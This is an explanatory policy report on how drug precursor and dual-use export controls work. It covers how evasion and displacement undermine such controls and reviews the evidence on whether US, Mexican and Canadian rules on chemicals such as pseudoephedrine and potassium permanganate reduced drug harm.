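# Lessons from precursor chemical and dual-use export controls on evasion and displacement

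## What are input controls, and how can harm move around them?

An input control is a rule meant to prevent a harm by restricting something needed to cause it. Governments have long used such rules against illicit drugs and chemical weapons by regulating trade in the chemicals used to make them. They also license exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology that have civilian uses as well as military or weapons uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied export licensing to the most advanced artificial intelligence chips. People who lose access to an input can give up, get it anyway or find another way to the same end, so a control may reduce a harm or only move it.

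A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of the final drug or weapon agent, while an essential chemical is needed to make the product but does not become part of it. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, give ephedrine as the precursor of methamphetamine and potassium permanganate as an essential chemical for cocaine. Officials often use the terms more loosely. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) on new drug precursor rules uses "drug precursor" for both.

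### Why governments restrict inputs

Most countries already punish people who make or sell illicit drugs. *Confronting unintended consequences* (2009), a chapter of the yearly report by the UN drugs office (UNODC), argues that arresting, trying and jailing individuals is slow, expensive and labour-intensive, and achieves little where social conditions or addiction give whole groups of people strong reasons to offend. UNODC wanted states to aim at shrinking drug markets, partly through joint action on precursors. According to Giommoni and colleagues, the expected effect is that losing a key chemical disrupts production, which makes drugs scarcer and raises retail prices, so people buy less and fewer of them come to harm.

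Price matters much less for chemical weapons. Controls there aim to stop or slow a weapons program, and the offender may be a government that no court can reach. The Australia Group is an informal group of states that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological weapons inputs. It began in 1985, after UN investigators found that precursors and equipment used in the Iran–Iraq war had come from Western countries.

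An input can also be handled by fewer people than the finished product. The European Commission counted about 4,000 companies in the EU with a licence or registration to trade in drug precursors in 2023, few enough for inspectors to visit, while some 3.1 million people in the EU used amphetamine-type stimulants in 2022. The true number of companies is higher because some dealers in bulk chemicals do not have to register.

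Most of what those companies sell is harmless. The same chemicals go into medicines, flavourings, batteries, fertilisers and water treatment, and lawful use in the EU averages 10.6 million tonnes a year. In 2023 national authorities reported about 2,100 seizures, stopped shipments and thefts, involving some 541 tonnes. Lawful use is nearly 20,000 times that amount, though nobody knows the true illicit volume. A general ban would do enormous damage to industry, so officials have to pick out illicit orders from a great many lawful ones. The paperwork is expensive, with customer declarations alone costing EU businesses about €22.5 million a year.

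A designer precursor is a chemical made to replace a controlled precursor while staying off the list of controlled chemicals. It has no known lawful use except in research, so banning it costs industry almost nothing, but officials first have to find out that it exists.

### The instruments, from list to pharmacy

Most of the other instruments depend on a control list, the legal schedule of items to which the rules apply. Governments write these lists, and traders must check their goods against them. The EU sorts drug precursors into four categories: chemicals that supply the core molecule of a drug, less sensitive substances, bulk chemicals with wide lawful uses, and certain medicines, which are controlled only in trade outside the EU. The Australia Group keeps five common lists, which cover manufacturing equipment and pathogens as well as chemicals. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group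 at 40*, describes them as de facto international standards. Lists grow as producers change their recipes. In 2024, states placed two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants under international control, according to *Report 2024* (2025) from the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the independent body that monitors the UN drug treaties. Some countries now list whole families of related chemicals, because officials can't keep up with producers by adding chemicals one at a time.

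The next controls apply to producers and wholesalers. Depending on the category, an EU company must hold a licence or registration, secure its premises, appoint a responsible officer, keep transaction records for three years, report suspicious orders and sell only to licensed or registered customers. A 1989 US law required wholesalers of listed chemicals to keep sales records that police could examine. These duties rely on private companies to detect suspicious orders first, since their sales staff see orders long before inspectors do.

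An exporter may need a licence, which permits a particular sale or set of sales, before goods can leave the country. The licensing authority considers the item, the destination, the buyer and the stated use. For drug precursors, the exporting government also sends the importing government a pre-export notification before the shipment leaves. INCB counted nearly 28,000 shipments through its online notification system in 2024, and the United Nations reported more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025.

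No list can name everything a weapons program might buy. A catch-all control fills part of the gap by requiring a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. In the United States, for example, an exporter who knows that an item will help make chemical or biological weapons needs a licence, however ordinary the item and whatever the destination, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*. The Bureau, which licenses most dual-use exports, can also notify a company directly that a specific sale needs a licence. It also publishes lists of restricted buyers, and a sale to one of them can require a licence even if the goods alone would not. EU drug law uses "catch-all" for a weaker measure, which lets national authorities ask about orders, enter business premises and stop consignments.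 Member states may choose not to adopt those powers for unlisted substances.

An end-user statement requires the buyer to declare in writing what the goods are for. EU precursor rules require such declarations, and since 2003 Canada has required them when licensed dealers in methamphetamine precursors sell to unlicensed buyers. People who handle the EU declarations told the European Commission that they are easy to falsify. Because a statement is only a promise, officials also carry out end-use checks, which are visits before or after export to confirm who has an item and how it is used. US inspectors can rate a check favourable, unfavourable or unverified. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) defines an unverified check as one that the officer could not complete, for instance because the company could not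 be found.

Retail quantity limits apply to shoppers and shopkeepers. The standard example is pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that is also a methamphetamine precursor. *Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse* (Freeman, Talbert and Troske, 2016) gives the US federal limits as 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, with a log of every buyer. A patient taking the maximum dose every day for a month would need 7.2 grams, so the limit should not affect anyone treating a cold. At first, determined buyers could evade it by going from one pharmacy to the next, because each kept its own paper log. By January 2016, 32 states had responded with electronic tracking, which lets a shop see purchases made elsewhere and refuse the sale.

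Prescription rules are the strictest control short of a ban. The buyer must see a doctor first, so doctors and pharmacists control access. In 2016 Oregon and Mississippi were the only US states with such a rule for pseudoephedrine. Mexico introduced one in 2007 and banned the sale of the drug a year later.

### Evasion and displacement

Evasion means getting the controlled input despite the control. The buyer who goes from pharmacy to pharmacy is evading, and so is a company that practises diversion, which means passing a legally made or sold item to a forbidden user or use. Transshipment, which means sending goods through an intermediate country, is usually ordinary commerce, but traders also use it to hide where goods are going.

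Displacement occurs when a control causes harm to move to another supplier, place, method or product. This can happen even when the control works as written, with the old source cut off and nothing for police to prosecute at home. Better records and inspections can catch evasion, while reducing displacement requires wider control lists or matching rules in other countries. One event can involve both, as when a gang buys a chemical legally abroad and then smuggles it home.

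There are four kinds of displacement to keep apart:

- **By supplier.** Another producer or seller takes over the business. After Canada tightened its rules on methamphetamine chemicals in 2003 and 2004, Mexican producers filled the gap, on the reading of Giommoni and colleagues.
- **By jurisdiction.** The activity moves to a place with weaker rules. When the Czech Republic restricted methamphetamine precursors, traffickers turned to neighbouring countries that had not.
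- **By method.** Producers make the same thing in a different way. The EU listed one designer precursor of amphetamine in late 2013 and seizures of it fell, but a successor had appeared by 2018.
- **By product.** Users end up with something different. A less potent type of methamphetamine emerged in the United States after Mexico imposed precursor controls in 2005.

Real cases rarely fit only one of these forms, and the Canadian one plainly crossed a border as well. Criminologists, who developed the idea of displacement to study burglary and street crime, divide it differently, by time, place, target, tactic and offence. Hamilton-Smith gives a sixth form, in which a new offender replaces one who has been removed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* treats that as replacement and uses "displacement" only for changes the same offender makes. The broader usage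 seems better for chemical controls, since a drug does the same damage whichever group supplied it.

Displaced harm can be smaller than the original, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls benign displacement, or larger, which it calls malign. Suppose a measure prevents 100 crimes in one district, but 50 appear in the next district. The displacement share, the fraction of the activity removed by a control that reappears elsewhere, is one half, and the measure has prevented a net 50 crimes. It may still have made matters worse if the 50 new crimes are much more serious.

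Windle and Farrell (2012), in *Popping the Balloon Effect*, dispute an assumption common among critics of drug enforcement, that squeezing the trade in one place makes it bulge out equally somewhere else. They argue that traffickers chose their first location and methods for good reasons, so a forced move must leave them worse off. They cite a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, 68 of which found no displacement and none of which found complete displacement. These results are encouraging, but they come from crime prevention projects, not international chemical markets. Displacement is also very hard to detect when it is scattered. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, quote the criminologist Ken Pease's warning that if thwarted burglars turn to several other crimes in several places, even total displacement would be hidden by the normal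 variation in crime rates.

Clarke and Weisburd argue that displacement depends on whether an alternative offers roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. One of their examples is a kind of input control. When suppliers in England and Wales removed the toxic content from domestic gas, suicides by gas ended and there was no substantial shift to other methods.

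### Delay, and benefits that spread

Even when supply recovers fully, it may take time, because producers have to find a new source, test a new method or build new contacts. In the meantime, less of the product is available. Among the drug controls that worked, Giommoni and colleagues report effects lasting from months to seven years. They count a temporary disruption as a real gain, because the overdoses and hospital stays it prevents are not just delayed. An evaluation that looks only at the end point will miss this gain.

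The opposite of displacement can also happen, when a measure's benefits spread to places, people, crimes or times it did not target. Clarke and Weisburd call this diffusion of benefits and attribute it to two mechanisms, deterrence and discouragement. In deterrence, offenders overestimate the risk. An English bus company put working cameras on two buses and dummies on three more, and vandalism fell across its whole fleet of 80. In discouragement, offenders no longer think the reward is worth the effort. On one British housing estate, replacing the coin-fed gas and electricity meters in some homes reduced burglary across the whole estate, because burglars could no longer count on finding cash. Windle and Farrell suggest that tighter accounting for chemicals at one port might similarly make smugglers ship less through other ports, but they do not present this as a finding.

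### Whose response matters

The same rule can stop one kind of actor and barely inconvenience another. Retail limits target casual offenders, such as people who make small amounts of a drug for themselves and a few acquaintances. They buy what they need in local shops and have little money or skill to get it another way.

Commercial criminal groups buy in bulk and can pay for chemists and couriers, so they do not depend on local pharmacies. Their interest in profit drives displacement, because a control that makes a drug scarce also raises its price, which draws in new producers. Not every group adapts. Windle and Farrell expect some to fold under pressure, others to continue at a lower level, and the rest to reorganise with considerable difficulty.

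Terrorist groups are not trying to make money, so a higher price alone will probably not deter them. But most have no industrial business to explain a chemical order and no established supplier, and a single suspicious enquiry can expose them. The Australia Group originally focused on states and, as Brockmann recounts, later extended its provisions to terrorists and other non-state actors.

States have the widest choice of responses. A government can buy through front companies, pay foreign firms to build a plant, learn to make the precursor domestically, or wait. An export control may only make a state's program slower and more expensive, but that can still be worthwhile if the delay allows enough time for diplomacy or a change of government.

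## How often have drug precursor controls worked, and how is that measured?

A precursor control has worked if there is less harm in total than there would have been without it. To calculate that, an evaluator needs to know how much of the activity reappears elsewhere and how harmful it is when it does. Let R be the harm that a control removes at its target, D the displacement share, and h the harm of a displaced unit relative to an original one. Then:

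Net harm avoided = R(1 − D·h)

In a hypothetical drug market, a rule removes 100 units of harm (R = 100), but 60% of the trade reappears elsewhere (D = 0.6) and does 1.5 times as much harm per unit (h = 1.5). The displaced trade causes 90 units of harm, so the rule avoids only 10. An official who looked only at the targeted trade would report 100 units avoided, and one who allowed for displacement but assumed the new trade was no worse than the old would report 40. The net gain falls to zero when D·h reaches 1, which in this market means a displacement share of two-thirds.

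D and h can also change over time, and D stays close to zero until producers find a replacement. An evaluator should therefore apply the formula to each period and add the results.

Few precursor studies estimate D or h directly. Freylejer and Orr, whose study is included in Giommoni and colleagues' 2025 review, came close by estimating that imports from Mexico cancelled 62–83% of the effect that US limits on cold medicines would otherwise have had on methamphetamine prices. Most researchers measure something closer to R in a single place, so how much displacement they can detect depends on their method and choice of indicator.

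### Separating the rule from everything else

None of the 26 studies in that review is a randomised trial, and 24 use an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after a dated event. For example, *Supply-Side Disruption in Cocaine Production Associated With Cocaine-Related Maternal and Child Health* (Delcher et al., 2017) examines a December 2006 US rule on a chemical used to make cocaine. It uses monthly counts of cocaine-related hospital stays by mothers and newborns from 2002 to 2013 to estimate the trend before the rule, any abrupt change when the rule began, and any change in the slope afterwards.

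The effect of a control is hard to isolate in monthly drug data because each month tends to resemble the one before, and many series rise and fall with the seasons. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore mistake ordinary drift for an effect. A team led by James K. Cunningham, which has done more of this work than anyone else, uses ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models to address this. These models describe how a series normally depends on its own past and estimate how far its average level shifted at the chosen date. Giommoni (2024) points out in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* that the method assumes the same underlying pattern holds before and after the rule.

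Something else that happened in the same month could have caused the change, so researchers add a comparison group, usually other drugs and sometimes neighbouring states. If cocaine use falls while heroin and marijuana use do not, a general decline in drug-taking probably isn't the cause. But comparing drugs can't rule out a cause that affects only cocaine, such as a crackdown in Colombia. And if users switch to the comparison drug, its rise will make the control's effect look larger than it was.

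Researchers can make a better comparison when states adopt similar laws at different dates, because the late adopters show what might have happened in the early ones without the law. They can also use the data to estimate when a change occurred. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, tested Czech arrests and poisonings for structural breaks, points where a series starts behaving differently. Most of the series broke around the time the Czech Republic tightened its rules. But a break can be a rise or a fall and can have any cause, and Giommoni and colleagues class the Czech rule as ineffective.

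### What the indicators can and cannot show

| Indicator | What a change can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price, adjusted for purity | Scarcity, whoever the supplier is | Buyers in other markets; more dangerous products |
| Purity | Dealers diluting a scarce drug, or producers using a poorer method | Buyers in other markets; users switching drugs |
| Seizures | A change in supply, or in police effort | Routes and suppliers that police have not found |
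| Laboratory counts | A change in local production | Imports and production abroad |
| Hospital and treatment admissions | A change in harm to local users | Harm abroad; other drugs, if the count covers only one |
| Deaths | The gravest harm, including from new products if the count covers all drugs | Harm abroad; non-fatal harm |

Price is the best measure for avoiding the mistake of reading a change of supplier as a drop in supply, because a replacement supplier brings the price back down. Laboratory counts are the worst, because if ten local laboratories close and one large foreign producer takes over their customers, the count falls to zero even though users notice no difference.

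Seizures are hard to interpret even in the place where police make them. *The effect of variation in high-level domestic drug enforcement* raises the possibility that changes in availability drive seizures, which analysts usually treat as a measure of enforcement. Cunningham's team interprets falling US cocaine seizures as a sign of scarcity, while the economist Daniel Mejía interprets rising seizures in Colombia as a sign of better enforcement, which would also produce scarcity. Both interpretations may be right, but they depend on knowing what the police were doing. US studies often take prices and purities from the same kind of record, a Drug Enforcement Administration database of seizures and undercover purchases, which is not a random sample of what users buy.

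Treatment admissions may fall because fewer people use a drug, but they also depend on the quality of treatment services. Surveys of drug use don't depend on police activity. However, Kilmer (2016) warns in *Uncle Sam's Cocaine Nosedive*, a chapter of LSE IDEAS's *After the Drug Wars*, that household surveys do a poor job of capturing heavy users of cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine, who account for most of the consumption.

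### The 14 successes

The 2025 review is the broadest attempt so far to summarize the evidence. Giommoni and colleagues searched 13 databases, screened 11,289 results and kept 26 studies from 2003 to 2023. Each study had to be quantitative, measure an effect on drug supply, use or harm, and meet minimum design standards from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. For an interrupted time series, that meant a clear intervention date and at least three observations both before and after it. The laws and outcomes differed too much to average the results, so the review describes each result separately.

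The 26 studies cover 37 interventions, of which the reviewers judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The 14 were five of the ten wholesale rules, seven of the 25 retail rules, and both cases in which the authorities shut down a company diverting chemicals. The ineffective ones tended to target chemicals that producers weren't using, affect only small producers, or leave suppliers free to find another source.

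Some effects were very large. The price of cocaine doubled after the 2006 US rule, and past-month methamphetamine use in the United States fell by 45% after Mexico closed a chemical company in 2007. Methamphetamine markets usually recovered within four months to two years, although use stayed down for much longer after the Mexican closure. Heroin markets were disrupted for two to five years, and cocaine markets for one to two years after a 1989 law and at least seven years after the 2006 rule.

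"Effective" covers some quite different results, though. The review does not list its 14 successes by name, but its breakdown by country and drug makes it possible to pick them out from its table of outcomes:

- Nine changed price, use or health. They are the US federal rules of 1989, 1995, 1997 and 2006, the company closures in the United States in 1995 and Mexico in 2007, Mexican restrictions that began in November 2005 and 2008, and an Australian rule of January 2006.
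- Four changed only the number of laboratories that police seized. These are all US state measures: one in Oregon, two in Mississippi, and a group of similar state laws that the review counts as one.
- One, a Mexican step in January 2005, changed only the chemical form of the methamphetamine that US police seized.

Nine of the 37 interventions, about a quarter, had a measured effect on drug use or users' health. That count may be too high, because for three of the nine the only such evidence is a change in treatment admissions. Admissions changed by 11–12% for a year after the Mexican restriction of 2005, by 15% after the 2008 ban, and by fewer than two a month in Australia. The other six interventions produced large changes on several measures.

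The count of successes could also be slightly higher. The review seems to count a 1995 US rule on a cocaine solvent as a failure, although the price of cocaine rose by 25% afterward. This is odd because it counts an Oregon store rule as a success on the basis of a fall in laboratory seizures. In some of the laboratory cases, nobody studied price or use, so a wider effect is possible, but in others researchers did and found no change.

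### Why 14 in 37 is not a success rate

A government considering a new precursor law can't conclude that it has a 38% chance of success, because the 37 interventions are not independent trials. The review counts Canada's three rules separately, although they came within 12 months of each other. It also counts two phases of one US retail law, six months apart, as two interventions, but counts laws in as many as 39 states as one. Later rules often closed gaps in earlier ones, so their effects depend on what was already in force.

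The sample is also narrow. Twenty of the 26 studies took place in the United States, and 23 concern methamphetamine. None concerns fentanyl, and the most recent intervention dates from 2010, before designer precursors became common. None of the studies examines enforcement in any depth, so it is unclear whether the successful laws were better or just more strictly enforced.

Twelve of the 26 studies come from Cunningham's team, and all twelve use ARIMA models, so any wrong assumption the team has made may recur across much of the evidence. Giommoni found a worrying inconsistency in how the team dates Mexico's pseudoephedrine restrictions. Two of its papers start them in November 2005, when the country began to cut imports. A third adds an earlier date, January 2005, when Mexico had only resolved to tighten its controls, and that date coincides with a sharp change in the data. The January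 2005 step is the Mexican one counted among the 14 successes. Giommoni reports no proof of deliberate manipulation and suggests that researchers register their analysis plans in advance.

Dobkin and Nicosia independently confirmed part of this work. They studied the 1995 US company closure, which happened around the same time as one of the federal rules, and also found higher prices and fewer hospital admissions. Giommoni finds the results on US methamphetamine rules in the 1990s convincing but is less sure about those on cocaine and heroin.

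### Did the cocaine and heroin rules cause the shortages?

The 1989 US wholesale law covered potassium permanganate, an essential chemical for cocaine, and acetic anhydride, an essential chemical for heroin. A 2005 rule extended control to mixtures containing acetic anhydride. In December 2006 the United States added sodium permanganate, a substitute for the first chemical that US companies had been making and exporting in growing quantities. Cunningham's team estimated these changes in the US market:

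| Rule | Price | Purity | Seizures | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine, 1989 | +36% | −4% | −28% | 1–2 years |
| Heroin, 1989 | +93% | −40% | −27% | 2–5 years |
| Heroin, 2005 (mixtures) | No change | No change | No change | None |
| Cocaine, 2006 | +100% | −35% | −22% | No recovery by April 2011 |

In *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption* (2016), Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan then looked for an effect on users. Using a US household survey with 723,283 participants, they estimated that the number of past-year cocaine users fell by about 1.9 million, or 32%, after the 2006 rule began, and that the number of past-month users fell by 29%. Neither number had recovered by the end of 2014. The numbers of heroin and marijuana users changed little when the rule began.

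If the rule did all this, a record-keeping requirement for chemical companies achieved more than most drug enforcement ever has. The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins wrote that the 2015 cocaine paper was either "the most important drug policy paper of this century" or wrong. In the title of his commentary, he asked whether the result was a miracle from a black box. The question is fair, because the data cover the US rule and US street prices but include no direct evidence of how laboratories in Colombia ran short of chemicals.

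Researchers disagree about why the market shrank, but there is no serious dispute that it did. Kilmer reports a RAND estimate that US consumption of pure cocaine fell by about half between 2006 and 2010. Using data beyond household surveys, RAND also estimated that the number of people using cocaine on four or more days a month fell by 22%. It put the rise in retail prices at a little over 40%, well short of the doubling that Cunningham's team found.

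Timing is the hardest objection to answer. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street, yet the US market appeared to change as soon as the rule began. Cunningham's team replies that cocaine makers had no stockpiles of the chemical, so they ran short at once. That explains a quick drop in production, but cocaine already on its way north should have kept the street supplied for a while. Dealers might plausibly raise prices in anticipation if news travels quickly along the supply chain. It is harder to explain why nearly two million people would stop using cocaine before much less of it had arrived. Giommoni notes that a delay of even six to 12 months would force the team to reconsider its conclusions.

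Colombia changed its policy at almost the same time. Juan Manuel Santos became defence minister in July 2006 and shifted the effort from destroying coca crops towards disrupting production and trafficking. Between 2006 and 2009, Colombian cocaine seizures rose by 60% and the number of laboratories shut down rose by 26%. Manual eradication also grew, from 6,000 hectares in 2004 to 96,000 in 2008, according to Kilmer's chapter. The area under coca fell from 157,000 hectares in 2006 to 100,000 in 2010. Eradication is a simpler explanation for that decline than a shortage of a processing chemical, although a shortage might have made coca leaf less valuable to farmers. Heroin and marijuana are not useful comparisons here, because these events would not necessarily have affected them.

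Kilmer considers 12 possible explanations, including violence in Mexico, a move by Colombian coca farmers into gold mining, growing demand for cocaine outside the United States and the ageing of heavy users. The price of cocaine had dropped by about 40% between 2000 and 2006, so one purely statistical explanation is that some of the later rise was a return to normal. Governments tend to act when a problem looks unusually bad, and such problems often ease without intervention. Kilmer allows that several causes may have combined in a "perfect storm".

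Good evidence also supports Cunningham's team. The same kind of rule preceded a shortage twice, 17 years apart. The 2005 heroin rule had no effect, apparently because heroin makers seldom used the mixtures it covered, so the method does not always show a success. The world's largest producer of potassium permanganate is an American company, which makes it more plausible that US paperwork rules could have an effect in Colombia. Maternal and newborn hospital stays also fell, in records that do not depend on drug seizures. However, the University of Florida's *Federal Law Regulating a Chemical Needed to Make Cocaine Helps Protect Mothers and Babies* (2017) reports that the researchers who found that fall also named coca eradication as a possible contributor. It also reports that cocaine deaths rose by 62% between 2010 and 2015, which fits badly with a shortage lasting until 2014, although those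 deaths can involve other drugs too.

The evidence on heroin has had less scrutiny. The 1989 effects were large, but the heroin study had no comparison series. Heroin, like cocaine, also has a long supply chain. The supply came mainly from Mexico and Southeast Asia, so the US law would have had to disrupt producers in two distant regions at nearly the same time.

Caulkins proposed that other researchers replicate the analysis with the same data, test for the effect in other countries, and gather different kinds of evidence, such as interviews. Tests in other countries would be especially informative because, if laboratories in South America ran short of a chemical in 2006, prices should have risen and purity fallen in every country they supplied. Giommoni and colleagues were still asking for that test in 2025. Until someone runs it, the 2006 rule is best treated as a probable contributor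 to the cocaine decline, though how much it contributed is unknown.

Caulkins doubts that findings about cocaine extend to synthetic drugs. In an interview for Brookings' *The Killing Drugs* (2024), he agreed that, in theory, makers of synthetic drugs depend on precursors, but said that precursors are also "pretty easy to make". He added that producers can replace seized synthetic drugs in a day or two, while replacing a lost crop takes a growing season.

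### Displacement in ordinary crime

Research on burglary, theft and street crime is more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), the review that Windle and Farrell cite, covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making particular crimes harder or less rewarding to commit. Those evaluations contained 574 separate checks for displacement or its opposite, a spread of benefits. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and a spread of benefits in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the original gain, so the typical project still reduced crime overall.

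These percentages are rough. Two reviewers marked whether each result was consistent with the possibility of displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. The 26% is the share of checks that found some sign of displacement, not the share of crime that moved, so it can't be used as D in the formula.

The pattern does seem to hold beyond single streets. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of measures in medium-sized and large areas and also concludes that displacement was not common. But evaluators in this field generally look for displaced crime nearby. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), for instance, covers studies that tested for effects in areas close to the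 policing. Searching the surrounding streets makes sense for burglary, but it would have missed the Mexican laboratories that took over from American ones.

When a methamphetamine producer quits, his customers also remain for a replacement to supply, whereas a burglar has no customers to leave behind. The crime reviews are good evidence that displacement is not always complete, but they probably understate how much displacement to expect in a drug market.

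## Did limits on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine reduce methamphetamine harm?

Controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine have reduced methamphetamine use and the hospital visits it causes, but mainly when they cut off bulk supply, and most of the gains faded within a few years. Limits on pharmacy sales eliminated thousands of home laboratories, but researchers detected no fall in drug use, mainly because commercial producers, who bought in bulk, supplied most of the drug.

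Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are promising targets for control because making them takes a large and complex industrial process. Nine factories worldwide produce them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, a summary of reporting by the Portland *Oregonian*. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, point out that methamphetamine's other ingredients are much harder to control because they have many lawful uses and plenty of substitutes.

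### Cutting off bulk supply

The first US law took effect in 1989 and covered the two chemicals as bulk powder, but not as tablets. A 1995 law added ephedrine tablets and gave the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) more oversight of suppliers. In 1997, tighter wholesale rules began to apply to medicines that combine a precursor with another drug. The table gives the main results from the review by Giommoni and colleagues for these laws and for the closures of two companies that diverted chemicals.

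| Control | Price | Purity | Admissions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law, 1989 | Rose | −17 points | Hospital −35% in California | Purity began to recover after three years |
| US law, 1995 | Rose briefly | −68 points | Hospital −48% to −71% in three western states | Hospital admissions began to rise after six months |
| US company closure, 1995 | Tripled | From 90% to 20% | Hospital −50%, treatment −35% in California | Price in four months, most other measures within 18 |
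| US law, 1997 | Rose | −29 points | Hospital −25% to −77% in three western states | Hospital admissions began to rise after a year |
| Mexican company closure, 2007 | No estimate | No estimate | Treatment −56% in Mexico, −48% in Texas | During 2008 |

The best evidence comes from the 1995 closure. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that price, purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests all changed as expected in a shortage. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so a general shift in drug-taking or record-keeping is unlikely to explain the results. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, although officials often expect a drug shortage to reduce crime.

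Price recovered in about four months, while purity and admissions took up to 18 months, so an evaluator who looked only at price would have missed most of the benefit. Purity and admissions may have recovered more slowly because dealers kept selling a diluted drug at the old price, or because some users took a while to return.

The 1995 law and the 1995 closure came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. Purity fell by about 68 points nationally in the study of the law and by 70 points in California in the study of the closure, so both studies very probably measured the same shortage, but the review counts them as two successes. How much each contributed matters to policymakers because a new law and a raid on one company require different things of a government.

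The evidence on the other two US laws is weaker. After the 1989 law, methamphetamine arrests in California fell by 44%, but heroin and cocaine arrests fell too. That could be because the law also covered chemicals for making those drugs, or because something else was reducing arrests for all three. Two studies of the 1997 law found that methamphetamine arrests in California fell, one by 60% and the other by 17%, with a further drop of about 21% a year later. Treatment admissions fell by 31% in California for four years and did not change in Texas, where there were already few.

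An earlier phase of the same legislation, in 1996, had no effect on admissions, arrests, price or purity, apparently because it covered products that large producers seldom used. At about that time, treatment admissions of people who smoked methamphetamine rose by 40% in California. Cunningham's team linked this to the spread of Mexican methamphetamine, which users typically smoked. Mexican suppliers later replaced many American laboratories.

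### Mexico and Canada

Mexico began to limit imports in 2005, after a study found that the country was buying more pseudoephedrine than its lawful users needed. It added controls on distribution in 2006, a prescription rule in 2007 and an import ban in 2008. The ban was the first in North America to cover all imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, according to Medical Xpress' *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions* (2010).

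Cunningham's team tracked treatment admissions in Mexico and Texas through these changes, using admissions for cocaine, heroin and alcohol as comparisons. The closure of the company in 2007 had by far the largest effect, cutting methamphetamine admissions by about half in both places. The import limits and the ban had much smaller effects, and the ban's effect did not extend to Texas. The prescription rule had no measurable effect. One action against a large diverter therefore seems to have reduced admissions more than any change in the law. The import limits may still have mattered, since they probably made the company harder to replace.

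The length of the Mexican shortage is less clear. The effect on treatment admissions ended in 2008, yet US household surveys still showed reduced methamphetamine use in 2014. Such surveys tend to miss heavy users, who are also the people most likely to need treatment. Freeman and colleagues report that US treatment admissions for methamphetamine peaked in 2005–2006 and fell every year until 2011. The market therefore did shrink for several years, but the decline began before the closure, so the closure can't be the whole cause. Mexican producers eventually recovered by switching to a method that needed neither ephedrine nor pseudoephedrine.

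Canada's three rules of 2003 and 2004, which licensed and registered dealers, show that a bulk control can also fail. Hospital admissions for methamphetamine in Canada rose by 20% after the second rule and 21% after the third. Some US producers had used Canadian chemicals, but US methamphetamine purity rose by about 16 points after the first rule and 14 after the second, then fell by 14 after the third. Licensing chemical companies is unlikely to have sent more people to hospital, so the Canadian market was probably growing anyway. The rise in US purity is consistent with Mexican producers taking over the business.

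### From bulk powder to cold medicine

The US laws pushed producers from one form of the same chemicals to the next. When bulk powder became hard to buy, they turned to tablets. Congress then regulated tablets but exempted blister packs. A law passed in 2000 lowered the amount a customer could buy but kept that exemption. *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?* (Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive, 2011) found that methamphetamine became cheaper and purer after the 2000 law, and found no change in treatment admissions or laboratory seizures.

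By then cold medicine had become the main source for home laboratories. Police reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, including dump sites and finds of chemicals or glassware. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy and made shops keep it out of customers' reach. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act imposed purchase limits nationwide in April 2006 and added identification and logbook rules that September.

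### What the state limits achieved

Laboratory incidents fell from about 24,000 in 2004 to 7,000 in 2007, but the decline started before most of the laws took effect. Dobkin and colleagues separated the effect of the laws from the general decline by comparing states that acted early with states that acted later, month by month, while allowing for permanent differences between them.

The laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36%. Small laboratories declined by 32% and medium-sized ones by 54%, while the estimated 22% decline among the largest was not statistically significant. Total production capacity within a state fell by less, about 26%, because the surviving laboratories tended to be bigger. If the number of the largest laboratories did not actually change, capacity fell by 17%.

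These figures depend on how many laboratories police find. Logbooks gave some police departments a reason to visit people whose names kept appearing, so police may have found a larger share of laboratories after the laws than before. If so, the true fall was somewhat greater than 36%. McBride and colleagues, who studied only states that acted early, found a larger effect. They estimate that state laws reduced seizures of small laboratories by 48% and that the federal purchase limits cut the remainder by 33%.

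Dobkin and colleagues could find no matching change in the wider market:

- **Price.** The estimates ranged from a fall of $1.83 a gram to a rise of $2.89, against an average of $49. None was statistically significant.
- **Purity.** It rose slightly, by 7–10% of its earlier level, which would make sense if professional producers were replacing amateurs.
- **Use.** The share of workers who failed drug tests did not change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 10%. Hospital drug tests also showed no change, with more uncertainty.
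- **Arrests.** Arrests for selling or possessing drugs in the category that includes methamphetamine did not clearly change.

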